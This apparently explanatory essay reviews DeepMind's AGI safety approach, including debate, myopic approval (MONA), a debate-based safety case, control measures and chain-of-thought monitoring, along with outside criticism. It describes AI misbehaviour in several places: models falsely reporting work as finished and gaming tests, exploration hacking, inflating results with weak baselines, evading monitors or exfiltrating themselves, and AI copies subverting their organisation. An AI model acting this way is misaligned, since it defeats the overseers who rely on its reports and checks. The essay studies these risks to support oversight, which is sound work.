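Erdil and colleagues estimated the figure of 0.83 in 2024 for computer chess, the field with the best data. Its standard error is 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away. For computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of problem-solving software, the median estimate was above 1, but not significantly so. The data therefore fit both an accelerating and a slowing path. The model also leaves out experiments, which need computing power as well as ideas, and so it is too optimistic about growth. But it also holds computing power fixed, though developers would probably keep adding more.

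Economists disagree widely about how soon AI might speed up economic growth. Shah and colleagues cite Nordhaus, who puts very rapid growth a century or more away, and Davidson, whose median estimate is that AI would take three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to nearly all of it. In a survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. DeepMind assumes only that acceleration is plausible enough to plan for, and none of this work shows that it is likely.

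Shah expected AI to accelerate AI research fairly gradually. He told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that people confuse better tools with additional researchers. Software now does most of the circuit drawing that chip designers once did by hand, yet chips kept improving at a steady rate. An AI that writes code very well would also be a tool, because it can produce ideas about coding but not about the rest of AI research. Growth accelerates when AI can produce ideas across the whole field and developers can run more copies of it, which Shah thought might be a decade away. He also expected the first automated researchers to be expensive, perhaps more so than people, because they would explore many dead ends to make up for weaker judgement. Costs would then fall, and the acceleration would take years rather than months.

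He proposed measuring progress to settle the question. DeepMind had worked with the research organisation Epoch AI to combine many benchmarks into one score for models released since 2020, and progress on that score looked linear.

Shah was still fairly confident that growth would eventually accelerate if people used AI widely for research and did nothing to prevent it. He was mainly unsure when this would happen. Estimates of the returns to research are too uncertain to settle the timing, so DeepMind's decision to prepare early looks sensible.

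### The dispute over "alignment homework"

In *On Google's Safety Plan* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz praises DeepMind for publishing its thinking but thinks its core plan, like everyone's, is to have future AIs do our "alignment homework". He considers this one of the worst tasks to give an AI, because the AI would have to be extremely well aligned and understand almost everything. He also thinks nobody has a practical alternative left. He quotes a passage in which DeepMind's researchers say their paper does not fully cover some possibilities, including automated researchers developing future safety methods.

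He calls this plan bootstrapping, a word DeepMind also uses for having one generation of AI judge the next. But an AI judge can apply methods that people designed, whereas an AI doing safety research would have to find the methods itself. A developer could therefore rely heavily on AI judges without asking any AI to solve an open problem in alignment.

Shah rejected the homework description in an online discussion in late 2025 or early 2026. He pointed out that AI-driven safety research appears in the paper's background assumptions and is not prominent in its section on misalignment. He compared using AI for safety research to hiring people. There is a lot of safety work to do, so he wants to hire competent people, including people more competent than he is. Some hires may be disruptive, and others may produce work that looks good only because their manager is bad at evaluating it. He accepted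 that these risks need managing and are more severe with AI. But he said it would be misleading to describe his safety plan as hiring people and having them do the work.

In a later comment, Shah said he had offered the paper only as evidence against a claim about DeepMind's intentions. So his objection doesn't show that DeepMind could manage without AI doing safety research if progress became very fast.

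Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, extended the comparison. He imagined a growing charity that hires ten thousand copies of one person, each thinking 50 times faster than anyone else. Some of the copies work in personnel. If they share the founders' aims, they may do the job better than the founders could. If they don't, they can recruit more staff like themselves, change the organisation's culture and eventually push the founders out, so one bad decision about who runs hiring could determine the charity's future.

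Kokotajlo thought current models gave reason to worry. He said they sometimes claim to have finished work they have not done, and may search a computer for the tests that will grade them and write code that passes only those tests. The copies in personnel keep improving the loyalty tests, each new group of hires scores better, and the founders grow more confident. But the founders' friends worry about much more capable future hires, and today's good scores are weak evidence about how loyal those hires will be.

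Shah replied that people do all of this too. Candidates prepare for interviews, employees mislead their managers and senior staff flatter their bosses. People may be better than AI at not getting caught. He said that if these were the only problems with AI-driven research, he would be optimistic enough to work on something else. His reasons were that organisations already have imperfect remedies and that developers have many more ways to shape and restrain an AI than a manager has with an employee. He agreed, however, that current systems are not yet capable enough for their good behaviour to be more than weak evidence against future scheming.

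Kokotajlo answered that organisations often drift from their founders' aims, and that a 50-fold speed advantage would make this much worse. Shah thought the speed made only a modest difference compared with having 100 times as many staff, which some companies and governments have.

The comparison with a large workforce is imperfect because copies of a model share their weaknesses. One of 10,000 different employees will probably notice a mistake that others miss, but 10,000 copies of one model may all miss it. Shi and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped more than a model's and a person's did, so using a different model as the checker would remove only part of the problem. This favours Kokotajlo's view that errors could compound, but it also supports DeepMind's practice of keeping people in the process.

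### How much would people hand over?

Another participant in the discussion described several degrees of delegation. Developers already use AI to watch for cheating during training. They could next ask it to design a debate method that meets criteria people have written down, or to make progress on a goal that people can recognise but not state precisely, such as better ways of training for honesty. With the most delegation, people would hand over all of the research, check a little of it and ask the AI to make sure that future systems are safe. Only this last arrangement clearly counts as "homework", but the distinction is less clear if AI has to find radically new techniques.

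The same participant argued that developers can avoid the far end only if today's most promising methods keep working however capable AI becomes, or if people keep up well enough to guide the search for new ones. Shah thinks DeepMind's two lines of defence could extend to superintelligence, but he expects unforeseen problems. He told 80,000 Hours that his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, and that if it were unprepared for what was coming, the response might include slowing or pausing development. So DeepMind's approach does not require a complete handover, but avoiding one during rapid acceleration may require the company to slow down.

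One problem Shah suggested leaving until later is that some questions about the observer's own place in the universe may have answers that depend on who is asking. A perfectly aligned AI could then reason correctly and still reach different beliefs from a person's, which would affect whether people should delegate such research to it.

### Would safety research keep pace?

Shah told Wiblin that an AI that speeds up capabilities research should also be able to speed up safety research, provided companies devote the computing power to it. In the kind of safety research he favours, people look at what is going wrong with current models, forecast what will go wrong with the next few and fix it with ordinary machine-learning methods. This looks very much like the research that makes models more capable. He was more worried about governance, which needs different skills and whose practitioners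 may be less willing to use AI.

*Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* doubts that companies would devote the computing power to alignment research. Companies already assign most of their human researchers to making AI more capable. A company with human-level AI would probably divide its AI researchers in much the same way, especially with a competitor only a few months behind. Safety research would then move faster than it does today but still lag behind work on capabilities. The objection concerns companies' priorities, so technical progress on oversight would not answer it.

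Safety research could also fall behind for a technical reason. Shah attributes AI's rapid progress in software engineering to heavy investment by companies, plentiful data and rewards that a program can partly check. He doubts that the more conceptual kinds of alignment research have the same advantages. He is therefore more confident that safety will keep pace in research that consists mostly of running experiments than in finding out whether a whole approach is sound.

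Training an AI to be good at safety research also carries a risk. Shah recalled that two or three years earlier, people had wanted to add alignment papers to training data to make models better at helping with alignment work. Opinion has since moved towards removing such material, because it might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI, and a misaligned model could use it to learn how to evade the planned safeguards. An AI doing safety research would need to know a good deal about those safeguards.

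### Why research is hard to oversee

It may take months to learn whether a research result is useful, which is far too long to wait before rewarding each action that led to it. Often there is also no known correct answer to compare the result with. If an AI proposes a new way to detect deception, developers can try it on models they have trained to deceive, but they can't directly check whether it would detect a model that had become deceptive on its own.

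Flaws can also be very hard to see. Shah told 80,000 Hours that human researchers commonly compare their new method with a standard one, called a baseline, but spend much less time adjusting the baseline to work well. This makes the new method appear better than it is. The researchers usually don't intend to mislead anyone, and the flaw is hard to spot in the finished paper, so a reviewer would often have to repeat much of the work to find it.

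An AI trained on reviewers' approval could learn the same habit, because a weak baseline makes its results look more impressive. It could do this without a long-term plan or any wish to sabotage the research. An AI could also try its best and still produce convincing but mistaken theory. Such mistakes may be harder to notice than open misbehaviour, since users see current models cheat in everyday tasks but may never get the chance to discover a subtle error in an argument about future systems.

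Debate could help here. A second AI could object that the baseline received only a tenth as much tuning as the new method, and the judge could check that against the experiment logs. Debate would help less with a dispute over whether the results of a test on artificial deceivers apply to real ones, because neither side could point to a record that settles it.

### A safety case for an AI research agent

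The UK AI Security Institute worked through this problem in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which Irving co-wrote. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by producing false results. The developers train the agent through debate to be honest and continue the training while it is in use. The argument that the agent is safe rests on four claims:

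| Claim | What the developers would need |
| --- | --- |
| The agent has become good at debate | Evidence that training explored enough strategies and that the agent is not holding back |
| Being good at debate means that the agent is mostly honest | Rules under which honesty wins, and judges without serious systematic errors |
| The agent will not become much less honest in use | Continued training on the questions that come up in its real work |
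| The setting can tolerate some errors | Work in which a few false answers cannot cause a disaster |

The link between winning debates and honesty has the most research behind it. The debate theorems support it, but only for arguments that small errors do not overturn, and only if people judge the smallest claims correctly. But in DeepMind's 2026 training run, the critic learned to win by inventing errors, so an agent trained in the same way could be excellent at debate and still be dishonest.

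Continued training is meant to deal with new situations. A research agent will face questions that nobody thought of during training, partly because its own discoveries change what the company works on. Regular debates about samples of its work can correct a gradual decline in honesty, but they offer less protection against an agent that behaves honestly until a particular opportunity appears.

The tolerance for errors matters because the other claims imply only that the agent will be mostly honest. Suppose an agent reports 10,000 results a month and 1% of them are false. If the developers pick 2% of the results at random and check them perfectly, they have about an 87% chance of finding at least one of the 100 false ones. That is useful if real harm would take dozens of false results, but if a single one could do the harm, the developers have only a 2% chance of checking it.

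Much everyday research can tolerate errors because other experiments will eventually expose them. Kokotajlo's argument centres on tasks that cannot tolerate errors: reporting that the next model is safe to release, and deciding how to train the system that will judge all later systems. The safety case is therefore more convincing for an agent that runs experiments than for one that decides when AI is safe.

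The weakest claim at present is probably that the agent has become good at debate. Reinforcement learning only strengthens strategies that the model tries, so if the agent never tries the best argument against some false statement, training cannot teach it to use that argument. A misaligned agent might even avoid certain arguments deliberately, which researchers call exploration hacking. The safety case therefore relies on guarantees about exploration that nobody yet knows how to give for a large language model. Developers can measure how often the agent wins, but an agent that holds back on a few subjects may have much the same record as one that has reached the limit of its ability.

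Shah told 80,000 Hours that in the medium term he expects DeepMind to use a different argument for AI inside the company, probably one based on control, meaning safeguards that limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned. An agent would have its own identity, separate from that of the employee it works for, and would start with few permissions. It would have to request each further permission and explain in writing why it needed it, which would give investigators evidence if the reason turned out to be a lie. A monitor would read the agent's reasoning and send suspicious cases to people. These measures make it harder for an agent to steal a copy of itself or run without supervision, but they do less to prevent misleading research results, because the agent has permission to produce results.

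### What myopic approval could add

In the safety case, debate tests whether the agent's answers are honest. But a research project is also a long series of actions, and the agent may have an incentive to take some of them only because they make later results look better. MONA, which rewards each step for how sensible it looks in advance, might reduce that incentive. This is an inference from DeepMind's coding and loan experiments, neither of which involved a research agent.

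In the weak baseline example, an agent might prepare the baseline, develop its own method and then compare the two. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a good final comparison rewards all of these steps, including the poor preparation. With MONA, an overseer would score the preparation before anyone knew the result. The agent would get no reward for making the later comparison look impressive with a careless baseline, even if the overseer never recognised the trick.

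Debate could improve those scores. Shah suggested to 80,000 Hours that the AI could explain how a step would help and that a debate could help the overseer predict whether it would. He also speculated that step-by-step scores might make current models more capable. A single reward at the end of a long task does little to show which actions deserve credit, whereas an overseer who scores each step can reward good tests and mark down a poor choice of software library. Scoring each step requires much more human input.

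MONA may suit research poorly, because important ideas often look unpromising at first. An overseer who scores ideas in advance may train the agent to propose only what experts already find sensible. That would matter less for routine experiments than for finding new alignment methods, where people would most need the agent's help. MONA also wouldn't stop an agent from fabricating a measurement, because that takes only a single step.

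## How did outside readers judge the approach?

Several critics of the approach began by praising DeepMind for publishing it. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the paper at length, wrote that he couldn't have produced such a document in any sane amount of time. He agreed with most of its assumptions, including that AI progress will not stop at human level and that powerful systems might arrive by 2030. But he expected amplified oversight to fail eventually and wrote that the whole thing felt hopeless.

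### How far can oversight scale?

Mowshowitz thinks his disagreement with DeepMind is about how capable AI can become before oversight breaks down. He thinks debate falls far short of DeepMind's goal, because it may expose a bad answer without revealing why the AI gave it. It also works only if the debaters don't collude and if judging an answer is easier than producing one. He doubts anyone could write down or read a full account of an AI's reasons.

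DeepMind's goal is a little less demanding than he suggests, because the judge has to reach the right verdict but doesn't have to understand every reason for it. A house buyer can rightly reject a house over a cracked foundation without understanding the rest of the surveyor's report. Approving the house is harder, because the buyer has to trust that the surveyor would have found any serious fault. Amplified oversight has the same weakness when a critic finds nothing wrong.

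Shah is more optimistic. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, he named amplified oversight and interpretability as the clearest examples of methods in the paper that could scale to powerful AI. The debate theorems partly support his view, but the recent ones cover only arguments that small errors do not overturn.

Mowshowitz proposed testing the method without waiting for smarter AI, by using less skilled judges. People who had never learned to program would assess code with AI help, and other non-experts would assess graduate-level economics or poetry. Varying the judges' skill would show how well the method works with smaller and larger gaps in ability between judges and AI. Some experiments have come close to this. In Wen and colleagues' study, critiques from a model that was better at mathematics helped judges a great deal, but they still got three in ten questions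 wrong. A mathematics question with a known answer is also simpler to judge than a large program.

He also asked what would happen after training. If a misaligned model finished training with good scores, the judge probably missed something, so a similar judge is unlikely to catch the model later. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, viewed the layered defences more favourably in *Import AI 407* (2025), comparing them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes but protective when stacked. He found little in the paper surprising, because other leading AI companies layer their defences in much the same way.

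How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same harmful actions as the first. If each check misses 10% of harmful actions, 1% get past both when their mistakes are unrelated, but 10% do when they have the same blind spots. DeepMind plans to address this by using different techniques for training and for checking, which Mowshowitz thinks will be very hard. He suggests giving the judge many times more computing power than the model it judges, whereas DeepMind plans to rely mostly on judges that use little computing power.

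Mowshowitz was also unconvinced by myopic training. The paper groups it with other ways of limiting how hard an AI optimises, and he describes this kind of limit as making the AI dumber on purpose. He doubts that a weaker optimiser would cheat less, because cheating is often easier. People who race through video games, for example, sometimes find a shortcut that is far easier than playing as the designers intended.

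This is a good argument against simply making an AI search less. It applies less to MONA, which withholds the later reward that makes a multi-step cheat worth learning, and so does not depend on cheats being hard to find. But MONA does reduce performance, as Shah acknowledged to 80,000 Hours, because a creative insight and a creative cheat look much the same to the overseer.

### Will progress be gradual enough to test each step?

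DeepMind can test its methods as it goes only if AI capabilities do not jump too far at once. The paper acknowledges that DeepMind would very likely miss some major problem if AI went in a single step from the chatbots of 2025 to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete.

Mowshowitz gives some weight to the arguments for continuity but still finds the assumption frightening. OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked to him like fairly sudden jumps from the outside, and he expects more jumps once AI speeds up AI research.

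Even smooth progress can have sudden effects. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 100 steps in a row without a mistake about 0.6% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will do so about 90% of the time. According to Mowshowitz, the paper treats threshold effects as the strongest argument against its assumption. He also expects an AI's behaviour to change abruptly once it is capable enough for a new strategy to work.

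Shah accepts part of this, since he thinks a model's inclination to misbehave can change considerably from one version to the next. In the December 2025 interview, later posted by a forum user as *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, he explained that he relies on a safety margin for capabilities. DeepMind sets its warning thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous, so a recent test of an earlier model can be enough to clear a new one. This works only if no jump in capabilities is larger than the margin. Mowshowitz asked how large a jump would break the assumption and found the paper unclear on this.

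One reader of the transcript thought Shah's beliefs should make him more pessimistic. Shah thinks that current models are limited and that people will eventually lose the ability to follow an AI's written reasoning. The reader inferred that the AI worth worrying about might think in a fundamentally different way, which would make much of today's alignment work irrelevant to it.

Shah is optimistic because he expects problems such as the difficulty of oversight to become visible early enough for developers to work on them. His optimism does not rest on current models, which do not yet make arguments that people struggle to follow. He concedes that DeepMind's methods must at some point transfer from AIs that could not take over to AIs that could, and that an AI might behave well until it knew it was strong enough. In *rohinmshah's Shortform*, he argued that this step is much smaller than the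 one from Gemini 3, then DeepMind's newest model, to superintelligence.

### What if amplified oversight fails?

In another exchange with Shah, a critic objected that the paper doesn't estimate how likely amplified oversight is to reach a dead end or be ready too late. The critic also objected that it doesn't say what DeepMind would do in either case, or whether the world would still have time to pause AI development.

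Shah agreed with this reading. He said he almost never calls the paper a plan, mostly because AI safety researchers have given the word a special meaning. He argued that other people do not expect a plan to include an estimate of its chance of failure. His example was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. He doubted that it had a long section on what would happen if United Nations gridlock prevented inspections.

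The critic confirmed that the Baruch Plan had no such section, but thought the comparison failed because the world would obviously have gone back to a nuclear arms race if the plan had broken down. The critic had little idea what DeepMind would do if amplified oversight fell short, and asked how anyone, without knowing that, could decide whether to let the company go ahead.

Shah's general answer is to keep forecasting and addressing risks, and perhaps to slow down or pause if DeepMind is unprepared. He told 80,000 Hours that the main obstacle to a worldwide pause is that people don't agree AI would take over, and that testing whether each further step is safe would produce the evidence to settle this. But he didn't say which results would make DeepMind stop. DeepMind could name those results even if any estimate of the chance of failure would be little more than guesswork.

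Another critic in the thread wanted a roadmap for superintelligence and offered ten-to-one odds that projects such as the Apollo programme had started with a list of core technical problems and possible solutions. Shah replied that the paper was also a roadmap by this standard, and complained that nobody outside DeepMind seemed to care whether it was consistent or likely to work.

This was an exaggeration. Mowshowitz had gone through much of the paper in detail, and in July 2025 AXRP had devoted an episode to its assumptions and methods, with co-author Samuel Albanie as guest. But the critic asking for a roadmap had relied on an AI-written summary of the paper, so Shah had some reason to be annoyed.

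Mowshowitz was most concerned about a sudden jump in capability during one of DeepMind's own experiments. He described the current response as pushing a big red alarm button. He wants companies to make strong commitments in advance about who may push it, when they should, and what happens next, because there will be little time and a lot of pressure not to push the button.

Shah doubts that AI companies' safety commitments work. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, he argues that a company can get out of a promise it made in a blog post, and that the best course of action changes as research advances. For example, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules for increasingly capable models, often used the language of commitment, and later versions removed much of it. Shah thought the changes were good. He would rather have outside auditors with enough access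 to judge what a company does.

His example also supports Mowshowitz's worry, because an unwritten intention to pause is even easier for a company to drop than a written promise.

### Disputes about the premises

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, said the concept of AGI was too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation, according to *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (Nolan, 2025). A Google spokesperson replied that the approach could apply to more than one definition of AGI and that a strict definition was not central to the argument.

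Khlaaf's criticism is stronger against the forecast than against the methods. People cannot check whether AGI has arrived by 2030 unless they agree on what counts as AGI, as the 2026 dispute over GPT-6 Astra showed. But debate, one of the methods, would be useful whenever people cannot check an AI's work themselves, whether or not they call it AGI.

Nolan also cited Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University. Marcus has argued that AI based on large language models cannot match human intelligence in every domain, partly because people can learn from few examples and have common sense. If he is right, the dangers DeepMind is preparing for are further away. The large advances since April 2025 make an early halt in AI progress look less likely than it did then.

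Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, which works on AI safety, called the paper an admirable effort but said that much more was needed, because AGI could arrive at almost any time and rapidly improve itself. He thought researchers were far closer to building such systems than to understanding how to control them. His objection is mainly about superintelligence, which the paper mostly leaves to later work.

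Mowshowitz questioned the paper's division of risks into four areas. He described it as a classification by fault, which can miss harms that are nobody's fault in particular. For example, someone might defer to an AI's good advice so often that they gradually lose control of their own life. The user means no harm, and the AI is neither misaligned nor mistaken. DeepMind would class this as a structural risk, but Mowshowitz thought that category fitted society as a whole better than one person and one AI.

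He also objected to tracing all misalignment to specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation. He regards the division as true by definition, because any unwanted goal can be attributed to instructions that were either wrong or incomplete. Instructions are always incomplete, because they can cover only a finite part of what people want. He worries that listing two ways for alignment to go wrong makes alignment sound like the normal outcome. The division is still useful because it shows that better oversight cannot address all misalignment.

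Axios presented the paper as part of a wider split between people determined to beat China to AGI and researchers afraid of releasing it before anyone can control it. Clark commended DeepMind for being honest about misalignment and was struck by how little attention such warnings received. He compared them to Ford announcing that its cars might one day decide to run over crowds, and Chrysler reporting similar problems.

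### What has DeepMind put into practice?

One commenter liked the paper but thought the leadership's reluctance to make moderate sacrifices held back safety at DeepMind more than a shortage of good plans did. The commenter later said the same of Anthropic.

Shah's description of his job partly supports this. His team advises but has no veto. If he thinks a model is unsafe, he tells Anca Dragan, who helps lead Gemini's post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves. She can recommend against a launch, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them both. Shah thinks it would be unhealthy for the safety team to treat the company as an adversary. He points out that DeepMind has paid for an AGI safety team for many years, though it didn't have to.

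He thinks the main difficulty is getting safety measures to work in a product. He told Wiblin that his team has plenty of ideas and knows what it needs to do. But Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as following instructions, running quickly and speaking several languages. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage any of the others, so DeepMind can make only a few safety changes at a time. By the end of 2025, the team increasingly needed people who would build the obvious safety measures and get them into the product.

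These explanations overlap, because a change that disrupts many other teams needs strong support from senior leaders. Both may also explain why debate and MONA might be slow to reach a product. Shah told 80,000 Hours that datasets, tests and monitors are fairly easy for a company to adopt. Filters outside the model are easier to update than the model itself. Debate and MONA, by contrast, change how developers train the model.

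Wiblin asked whether companies might soon use MONA on their most advanced models, and Shah answered "plausibly". He said MONA matters only when developers train models on long tasks with many steps, which had only really begun in 2025. He was also unsure how big a problem reward hacking was. His answer suggests that MONA was not yet part of Gemini's training. He also did not describe debate as something DeepMind already used for Gemini.

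In an August 2026 research experiment, DeepMind trained a Gemini model through debate on mathematics problems. Neither the interview nor the experiment shows that DeepMind has used debate or MONA to train a released model.

Shah was more definite about testing. Before every launch, DeepMind checks whether the model will, for example, help write a suicide note or incite violence, and he said it would not release a model if the results were bad enough. In June 2026, DeepMind published a roadmap for agent security, which relates more to the plan's second line of defence than to amplified oversight.

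#### Reading the model's reasoning

DeepMind has also emphasized monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay on the DeepMind Institute site, which does not officially represent Google, Shah and Dragan argue for preserving this ability. A monitor can check the reasoning for signs of scheming and deception, but only while models still reason in words people understand.

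In December 2025, Shah's median estimate was that monitoring models' written reasoning would remain useful for another four or five years. He argues that current language models pass information through a fixed number of layers in one direction, so they can take only a limited number of reasoning steps in a row before writing something down. Hard problems need more steps, so a model has to use its written text as working memory. That text is readable because models learn to reason from human writing, and he thinks later training is too inefficient to replace it with a new language soon. Once monitoring is no longer useful, he would rely on broader measures to limit the harm a misaligned model could do.

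Mowshowitz is less confident, because researchers had already found that models' written reasoning often left out what had influenced their answers. Shah's argument is compatible with this finding, since it implies only that a model must write down some of its work on a hard problem. A motive that takes only a few steps of reasoning may never appear in the text.

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a researcher whom Shah had advised on the subject welcomed that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to discuss monitorability in the documents they publish with new models. Shah told 80,000 Hours that he had wanted a section on monitorability in DeepMind's safety report because such a report carries the company's name and reaches many people.

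#### What outsiders can check

Shah does not think reports on a model's safety need enough detail for outsiders to check DeepMind's work. He said their main purpose is to record a formal decision that the model is safe to release. Mowshowitz had criticised the Gemini 3 Pro report for leaving out the results of a test that was important in ruling out dangerous hacking ability. Shah replied that the test was good enough for that decision but was still changing, so if DeepMind had published the results, it would have had to explain in the next report why the figures were not comparable. He thinks such details belong in research papers.

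A short safety report is a poor guide to which training methods DeepMind uses. Shah would like auditors to examine companies' practices directly. If that is not politically possible, he favours independent scorecards. His favourite was AI Lab Watch. Shah guessed that Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran it alone, spent about half his working time on it.
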